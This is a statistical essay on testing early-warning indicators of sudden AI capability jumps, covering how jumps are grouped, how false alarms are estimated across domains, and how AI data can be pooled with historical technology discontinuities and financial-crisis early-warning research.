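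When an indicator is compared with alarms raised at random, whether two jumps count as separate evidence depends mostly on the time between them. If alarms are random, catching AlphaGo's jump in Go doesn't raise the chance of catching AlphaFold 2's jump in protein structure prediction almost five years later, even if the two jumps have a similar cause. Shared causes matter more for predicting whether the indicator will work on the next jump. DeepMind built both systems using large neural networks, so an indicator based on DeepMind's computing budget might have risen before both jumps and still be useless for an advance made elsewhere.

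Jumps in different fields may not count as separate evidence if they happen close together. GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 came about six months apart, so one long alarm could cover both.

One independent advance can add more evidence than many extra benchmarks. In the earlier power calculation, a sixth jump doubled the chance of recognising a useful indicator, from 33% to 66%. Protein structure prediction could supply the sixth jump, but only if someone can compute the same indicator from data available in that field before 2020.

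### Scoring by advance

Before looking at the alarms, the scorer should list which apparent jumps belong to the same advance. A simple rule is to group jumps that depend on the same change of method or are so close together that a single alarm could cover them. Under this rule, the gains from o1 and the o3 preview count as one advance across all benchmarks. If a grouping is debatable, the scorer can report the result with and without it.

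Each advance then gets a single result, from a benchmark named beforehand. It would be a mistake to count an advance as signalled if an alarm preceded the jump on any of its benchmarks. If six benchmarks each had an independent blind alarm that was active 40% of the time, the probability that at least one was active at any given moment would be 1 − 0.6⁶, or about 95%.

If the indicator signalled some of an advance's benchmarks and missed others, the scorer can keep all the results and resample whole advances, using a bootstrap in which each draw picks an advance and takes all six of its results. For the invented record copied onto six benchmarks, this gives a 95% interval from 40% to 100%. Resampling the 30 apparent jumps one by one gives roughly 63% to 93%, which is far too narrow. Even the wider interval is narrower than the exact interval for four hits in five, 28% to 99%.

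Another check extends leave-one-jump-out scoring by leaving out one whole domain at a time. This works for Go, because AlphaGo's advance didn't affect the other benchmarks. It fails for mathematics if the same advances also raised programming scores, because the researcher can still see their dates in the programming data. If all five advances appeared in all six domains, the best of 20 blind indicators would average 80% on the left-out domain, as it does on the others, although its true hit rate is 40%. The researcher therefore has to remove every advance that affected the left-out domain from the other domains too.

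Epoch AI took a related precaution when it tested whether its choice of curve depended on a few data points. For series with one value per day, it removed blocks of consecutive days that made up 10% of the data, since removing a single day would change almost nothing.

### Do extra domains help to measure false alarms?

A proponent could accept all this and still argue for collecting data from many domains, because it might show how often the indicator gives a false alarm, even if it reveals little about the hit rate. False alarms occur in periods without jumps, which are plentiful, and six domains provide six times as much of this time as one.

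If the indicator is a single series, such as total spending on computing power, its alarms are the same in every domain and the extra domains add nothing. If each domain has its own series, false alarms in different domains can be partly independent. Suppose each of six domains has four false alarms in 90 quiet months, as in the invented record. Together they have 24 false alarms in 540 quiet months, or 45 years. The design effect, with r now measuring how closely the domains' false alarms coincide, gives these approximate intervals.

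| r for false alarms | 95% interval, false alarms per quiet year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 to 0.79 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 to 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 to 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 to 1.3 |
| 1 (same as one domain) | 0.15 to 1.4 |

If the domains are only weakly correlated, evidence from several of them gives a much more precise estimate of how often false alarms occur. A laboratory that runs extra security tests after every alarm in one domain could then expect an unnecessary round every one to three years. With evidence from a single domain, the estimate would range from nine months to seven years. At a correlation of r = 0.8, most of this gain in precision disappears.

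Domains where an advance brought no jump are especially useful because they can reveal false alarms. Reasoning models brought no acceleration on Epoch AI's index of WeirdML, a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. If a separate indicator for WeirdML had raised an alarm in the summer of 2024, along with those for mathematics and programming, its alarm would have been false. An indicator that can't predict which domains will jump may still be useful as a general warning, but a laboratory can't use it to choose which skill to test.

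None of this makes up for the shortage of jumps. Even if the scorer knew the invented indicator's long-run false-alarm rate exactly, a blind alarm would still do as well on the five jumps one time in eleven. Data from more domains can reveal that an indicator gives too many false alarms and can help a laboratory plan for them, but only more jumps can show that an indicator with few false alarms signals jumps better than chance.

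## Does adding jumps from technologies other than AI help?

AI has had too few jumps to test an indicator properly, but other technologies have had many more. A proponent could score an indicator on sudden jumps in ships, bridges, explosives and superconductors as well as on the five candidate jumps from AI. Estimating one indicator's performance from jumps in several fields together is called *pooling*. It makes sense only if someone recorded the same indicator before each jump and in the quiet periods between jumps, and if the indicator relates to jumps in a similar way in every field.

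Most AI measures are ruled out because the same indicator has to be measurable in the other technologies. The share of hard programming problems that a model solves at least once in a hundred attempts has no counterpart in bridge building. Research spending does have one, but it may not behave the same way in every technology. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, at about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably a sharp increase over earlier spending on explosives research. An indicator based on spending would have risen before that jump. It would have been less useful for the second working transatlantic telegraph cable, which arrived in 1866 after an eight-year delay that Grace attributes mostly to a lack of support.

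### How often jumps occur

Collections of past jumps are mostly useful for estimating how often jumps occur, not how well an indicator predicts them. Estimating how often they occur requires a list of trends and the dates and sizes of any jumps in them. Estimating an indicator's hit rate also requires its readings before each jump, and estimating its false-alarm rate requires its readings in quiet periods.

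The frequency of jumps still matters to someone who has just seen an alarm. If the acceleration detector of Ho and colleagues catches 80% of accelerations, an alarm from it raises a 10% probability of acceleration to 19%, but a 2% probability only to 4%. Data from other technologies might help in choosing between 10% and 2% as the starting probability. The data can't be used to estimate the detector's error rates unless someone also ran the detector on those technologies.

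AI Impacts compiled the largest collection of technological jumps after examining 38 trends in 21 areas. It measured the size of each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, the same measure used for the AI candidates.

| What AI Impacts counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Trends examined | 38 |
| Trends with a jump worth at least ten years | 20 |
| Trends with a jump worth at least a hundred years | 15 |
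| Jumps worth at least ten years | 88 |
| Jumps worth at least a hundred years | 39 |
| Separate events that caused the 88 jumps | 63 |
| Events that caused a large and robust jump | 10 |

"Large" means at least a hundred years of progress, and "robust" means that a researcher judged that the jump clearly departed from a well-established trend. The ten events begin with the Pyramid of Djoser in about 2650 BC and end with a superconductor discovered in 1987. The others are the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile. Four of the ten set records for crossing the Atlantic, so the ten events come from fewer than ten separate fields.

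AI Impacts (2019) found at least one large and robust jump in 12 of 38 trends, or 32%, but this isn't the chance that an ordinary technology jumps, because the researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. They first gathered about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress, partly by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching for images of abrupt graphs. They call their results a loose upper bound on the frequency of jumps in similar trends.

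### Why the counts differ

Some totals on AI Impacts' pages don't match. Grace's post gives the number of trends as 37 at the start and 38 in its summary. It also mentions eight or eleven jumps in two measures of Royal Navy warship size, while the project's main page gives eleven and six.

Several people worked on the project between 2015 and 2019, and their methods varied until the team made them more consistent in 2019. Grace says the more systematic methods turned up many departures from trend that don't look remarkable to the eye. The team also received better suggestions over time and corrected errors as it found them. Grace expected further small changes, but would have been surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three entries.

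The shape of the assumed trend can matter more than any of this. AI Impacts normally extended each trend as a straight line or an exponential curve. The sizes of the Royal Navy's warships fit a hyperbola better, a curve that rises ever more steeply as it approaches a particular date. Against a hyperbola, none of the warships is a ten-year jump, and the *Great Eastern* is 11 or 13 years ahead of trend instead of about 400.

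The forecaster Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, so he did not select trends because they had jumps. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies. The exact 95% interval is 13% to 38%, which includes AI Impacts' 32%, but the two counts measure different things. Sempere relied mostly on encyclopedia entries and his own judgement. He guessed that a third of his 12 would meet AI Impacts' standard for large and robust jumps, which would lower the frequency to 8%.

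### No indicator before the jumps

Neither collection is enough to test an indicator, because neither includes a separate quantity that might have risen before a jump, or the results of applying an alarm rule to years without jumps. AI Impacts recorded the past values of each trend, the size of each jump and notes on the circumstances. Sempere recorded a category for each technology and some dates.

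AI Impacts found that the 16 trends that measure a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 had 0.7. This may help someone decide which trends to watch, but a trend's category never changes, so it can't signal when a jump is near. Grace also noticed that 15 of the trends had a sharp change in their growth rate. In 14 of these, at least one such change coincided with a jump, which is too late to serve as a warning.

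The data could support a test of one simple rule: after a first jump, expect another. In 1986 a new superconductor put the record temperature for superconductivity 26 years ahead of its trend, and another in 1987 put it 140 years ahead. Of the 20 trends with a jump of at least ten years, 14 had more than one. But among the 12 with a large and robust jump, only two had a second. Much of the apparent clustering may therefore come from trends that were hard to extrapolate.

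Grace describes one case in which a real indicator might have worked. In 1945 the fastest way to send a weapon across the Atlantic was a plane that flew at 288 knots, and in 1957 a Soviet missile raised the speed to about 10,000 knots. An unpowered missile has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cover even the shortest transatlantic distance, so missiles could not make the crossing until they were far faster than planes. Someone who had tracked rocket speeds at any range could have predicted the jump.

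Planes overtook ships in a similar way. In 1903, the Wright brothers' first aircraft could reach about 30 miles an hour, the average speed of the fastest liners in 1909. But no plane could cross the Atlantic without stopping until 1919, and by then planes were about four times as fast as the liners. An AI version of this indicator would track a skill that can't raise a benchmark score until some other skill is good enough.

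This idea could be promising, but Grace proposed it after the fact. To test it, a researcher would have to list every fast-growing rival technology at each date, including those that stalled before reaching the threshold, and count the resulting false alarms.

The AI candidates are also smaller than the jumps in AI Impacts' collection. Every jump there equals at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and none of the AI candidates reaches ten. Part of the difference comes from measuring jumps in years. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which equals about 400 years of progress at the slow exponential rate of earlier warship growth. In a field where the record triples every year, the same fivefold leap would equal a year and a half. It is therefore unclear which jumps in other technologies resemble that of the reasoning models.

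### Forty jumps from elsewhere

Suppose a researcher reconstructs the invented indicator for other technologies and finds that it signalled 24 of 40 jumps, or 60%, with alarms covering 40% of the record, as they did in AI. In AI, it still signalled four of five jumps.

*Full pooling* treats all 45 jumps alike. The hit rate is 28/45, or 62%, and the exact 95% interval narrows from 28%–99% to 47%–76%. Blind alarms would do as well only 0.2% of the time. But the 40 jumps from outside AI could outweigh the five that matter. If the indicator had missed all five AI jumps, it would still have signalled 24 of 45. Blind alarms would do that well 4.8% of the time, so the indicator would still pass the usual 5% test.

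A researcher can instead discount the outside evidence. If each outside jump counts as a tenth of an AI jump, the 40 jumps become four and the 24 hits become 2.4. The estimate is then (4 + 2.4)/(5 + 4), or 71%.

| Weight of each outside jump | AI's share of the evidence | Estimated hit rate in AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 56% | 71% |
| 0.25 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 64% |
| 1 | 11% | 62% |

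Raising the weight on non-AI jumps from 0 to 0.1 moves the estimate by nine points, and raising it from 0.1 to 1 moves it by another nine. The choice between 0.5 and 1 therefore matters much less than the choice between 0 and 0.1. The scorer should fix the weight before looking at the results, because a proponent whose indicator did well in AI would prefer a low weight and a critic would prefer a high one.

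### Partial pooling

A *hierarchical model* replaces the arbitrary weight with an assumption about how much fields differ. Each field has its own true hit rate, and these rates scatter around a common average with a standard deviation S, the spread between fields. The model then pulls each field's observed rate towards the average, an approach called *partial pooling*. The weight that AI's own record keeps is approximately

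S² / (S² + E²)

Here E is the standard error of AI's observed hit rate. If the true rate is 70%, five jumps give a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/5), or about 20 percentage points. The estimate stays close to the average when fields are similar, because S is then small, and moves toward AI's own record as fields differ more. The figures below don't include any uncertainty in the outside average of 60%.

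| Spread between fields | Weight on AI's own record | Estimated hit rate in AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 6% | 61% |
| 10 points | 19% | 64% |
| 20 points | 49% | 70% |
| 30 points | 68% | 74% |

Counting each jump from another technology as a tenth of an AI jump gives AI's record a weight of 56%, which corresponds to a spread of about 23 points between technologies. Using a tenth is therefore a claim about how much technologies differ, which someone could in principle check.

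A few fields aren't enough for that check. Suppose the 40 outside jumps come from eight fields with five jumps each. If the true hit rate were 60% in every field, the observed rates would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 22 points. If the true rates also varied, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard deviation of the observed rates would rise only to about 24. An estimate from eight fields is uncertain by about a quarter, which is too imprecise to tell 22 from 24, and doing so would take hundreds of fields.

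More jumps in each field would reduce the effect of luck on its hit rate but wouldn't make up for having few fields. Suppose there were only three fields, each with enough jumps to know its hit rate exactly, and the three rates had a standard deviation of 10 points. If true rates follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for their standard deviation across fields in general would run from 5 to 63 points. An analyst who fits a hierarchical model to so few fields has to start by assuming how much hit rates vary between fields, and whether the answer is nearer 61% or 74% will depend largely on that assumption.

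The model also assumes that nobody had reason beforehand to think AI's hit rate would be above or below average. This assumption is doubtful for an indicator designed around AI benchmarks and then adapted to ships.

### A better estimate, but no test of whether AI differs

Even so, adding jumps from somewhat different fields can make the estimate more accurate than using AI's alone. Suppose the true hit rate is 70% in AI and 60% elsewhere. Full pooling gives 61% on average, nine points too low, but the estimate varies by only about seven points from sample to sample. The estimate from AI's five jumps is right on average but varies by 20 points. The table combines the average error and the sample-to-sample variation into one typical error, the root mean square.

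| True hit rate elsewhere | AI's five jumps alone | Outside jumps count a tenth | Full pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 points | 12 points | 7 points |
| 60% | 20 points | 13 points | 11 points |
| 50% | 20 points | 15 points | 19 points |
| 40% | 20 points | 18 points | 28 points |
| 30% | 20 points | 21 points | 36 points |

Counting jumps from other technologies equally with AI jumps gives a more accurate estimate than using AI jumps alone if the true rate in those technologies is between about 49% and 92%. Counting each outside jump as a tenth of an AI jump is less accurate than equal weighting when the fields are alike, but it still improves on AI jumps alone until the outside rate falls to about 32%. Discounting outside jumps heavily is probably the best choice for someone who must act on an estimate now, if comparable data exist.

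Adding jumps from other technologies can't settle whether the hit rate in AI is different, which is what a sceptic about pooling wants to know. If an indicator's hit rate elsewhere is 60%, signalling only one of five AI jumps is not significantly worse, because a true rate of 60% would produce one hit or none about 9% of the time. Only missing all five would be significant. If the true rate in AI were 30%, half the rate elsewhere, the indicator would miss all five 17% of the time, so the test would fail to detect the difference in five cases out of six. Adding a thousand more outside jumps would not change this, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the five in AI.

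### Pooling financial crises

Financial crises are rare in any one country, so economists have also had to decide whether to pool data across countries. Their data are better suited to pooling than data on different technologies, because statistical agencies publish the same quantities for many countries every year.

Davis, Karim and Liadze (2010), in *Banking Crisis in Asia and Latin America*, tested whether banking crises in the two regions have the same precursors. Their sample had 29 crises, 20 in Latin America and nine in Asia, across 20 countries. They used three kinds of model: the signals approach, which sets a threshold for each indicator; a *logit* model, which turns a weighted sum of indicators into a crisis probability; and a decision tree, which splits the data at one threshold after another. They fitted each model to Asia, to Latin America and to both regions together.

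The regions differed in every kind of model. The pooled logit model kept three indicators, while the Asia-only model kept seven, including exchange-rate depreciation and real interest rates. In Asia, the pooled model identified 25% of crisis years and the Asia-only model identified 65%. The Asia-only model also raised false alarms in 11% of quiet years, compared with 1% for the pooled model, but its advantage was still large. The gain didn't extend to Latin America, where the region's own model identified only 12% of crisis years.

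Under the signals approach, economic growth and the government's budget balance ranked first and second in both regions. Inflation ranked third in the pooled data even though it was among the worst indicators in Asia, apparently because most of the crises were in Latin America. Similarly, if most of the jumps in a pooled technology record came from warships and tall buildings, they would determine which indicator ranked first.

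The pooled decision tree flagged none of the crisis years, while Asia's own tree flagged 46% and Latin America's flagged 14%. The pooled result depends on the probability threshold Davis and colleagues chose, since that tree's riskiest branch had a crisis probability of 44%. They concluded that it is best to estimate the regions separately, and returned to the question in *Should multivariate early warning systems for banking crises pool across regions?* (2011). Karim also called the pooling assumptions "unsound" in a later study of bank capital and liquidity in the two regions.

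The 2010 results are weaker evidence against pooling than they seem, because Davis and colleagues scored the models on the same crises they had used to fit them. Seven coefficients fitted to nine crises will nearly always describe those crises better than three coefficients fitted to 29. The currency-crisis model by Sachs, Tornell and Velasco had seven coefficients too, and it did not fit the next crisis well. Davis and colleagues also counted every year of a crisis, so flagging a crisis that was already under way counted as a success.

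Fuertes and Kalotychou (2005), in *The Role of Heterogeneity in Early Warning Systems for Sovereign Debt Crises*, tested forecasts on new data, which is the more relevant test. They studied 175 government debt crisis episodes in 96 developing economies from 1983 to 2002, using a three-year warning window. Their models ranged from full pooling, which uses the same coefficients for every country and year, to *random coefficients*, a form of partial pooling that lets each indicator's effect vary between countries around a common average.

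The complex models fit the original data far better than the simpler ones. Fuertes and Kalotychou then tested the models' forecasts over a five-year period, fitting each model to 12 years of data, forecasting what came next, then moving the 12-year window forward and repeating the process. In this test, the fully pooled model gave the most accurate forecasts and beat simple benchmarks, such as assuming that a country's situation would stay the same. Allowing for differences between regions did not significantly improve the forecasts. The random-coefficient models generally did worse than the benchmarks.

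Judging by the fit, the countries did differ, but the differences were too hard to estimate to be useful in forecasting. Partial pooling therefore doesn't guarantee a better forecast than full pooling. It makes the model more realistic, but having to estimate the spread of many coefficients adds uncertainty, which can outweigh that benefit.

A middle course is to sort countries into clusters first, as van den Berg, Candelon and Urbain (2008) suggest in *A cautious Note on the Use of Panel Models*. They question the assumption that the same factors cause all crises. *Towards a Unified Statistical Framework to Evaluate Financial Crises Early Warning Systems*, a presentation on scoring crisis warnings, takes this approach, fitting a model within each cluster and giving each country its own baseline risk.

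Clustering works well when data are plentiful. *Early Warning System for Non Performing Clients* (2025) used 5.5 million observations from a large European bank to predict which corporate clients would stop repaying their loans. Splitting the data into clusters, fitting a model to each and combining the models gave better predictions on new data than one pooled model. A researcher with five AI jumps and a few dozen from other technologies has far fewer events than even Fuertes and Kalotychou had, too few to work out from the data which technologies belong in a cluster with AI.

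The debt-crisis result supports pooling data only across fields that are about as similar as those 96 economies. All of them borrowed money, and the World Bank published the same 24 economic and financial indicators for each. Pyramids, telegraph cables and language models have no such common set of measurements.

### Where pooling technologies did work

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) successfully pooled historical data on 53 very different technologies, though their purpose was to estimate how far off a forecast of future costs is likely to be. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a steady amount each year plus a random shock, part of which carries over into the next year. They then made forecasts using only the data available at various past dates and measured the errors against the costs that followed.

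Leaving out the carry-over, the typical error of a forecast h years ahead, based on m past yearly changes, is

K × √(h + h²/m)

K is the usual size of the technology's yearly shocks. The h under the root accounts for future shocks, and h²/m accounts for uncertainty about the steady rate. With five past changes (m = 5) and a five-year forecast (h = 5), the root is √10, or 3.2. A technology with yearly shocks of about 5% then has a typical error of 16% on the logarithmic scale, and one with shocks of 20% has a typical error of 63%. Divided by K, both errors are 3.2. After scaling of this kind, errors from different technologies and forecast lengths followed approximately the same distribution.

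The pooling worked because Farmer and Lafond had the same quantity, cost, for every technology and let each technology keep its own rate of progress and volatility. They pooled only the pattern of the remaining errors. They also didn't have to wait for rare events, since nearly every year in every series could start another forecast. And they could compare the scaled errors across technologies to test the assumption of a common pattern. An indicator's hit rate has none of these advantages, because each jump provides one hit or miss and there is no known way to rescale the result from one field to another.

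Even this kind of pooling can give some fields too much influence. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) averaged scaled forecast errors in a similar way and noted that some technologies were more heavily represented than others.

The method could still help decide which events count as jumps. A scorer could measure how far an advance exceeded the forecast, in units of the trend's own yearly shocks, instead of how many years early it came. That would put the *Great Eastern* and a language model on a common scale. Farmer and Lafond studied costs, so someone would first have to check that benchmark scores behave similarly. The series would also have to be long enough. With five past yearly changes and normally distributed shocks, the next year's gain would have to miss the forecast by about three times the estimated size of a shock to fall outside the 95% range.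 The calculation is impossible for AlexNet because the ImageNet contest had run only twice before, and a single yearly change gives no estimate of how much such changes vary.
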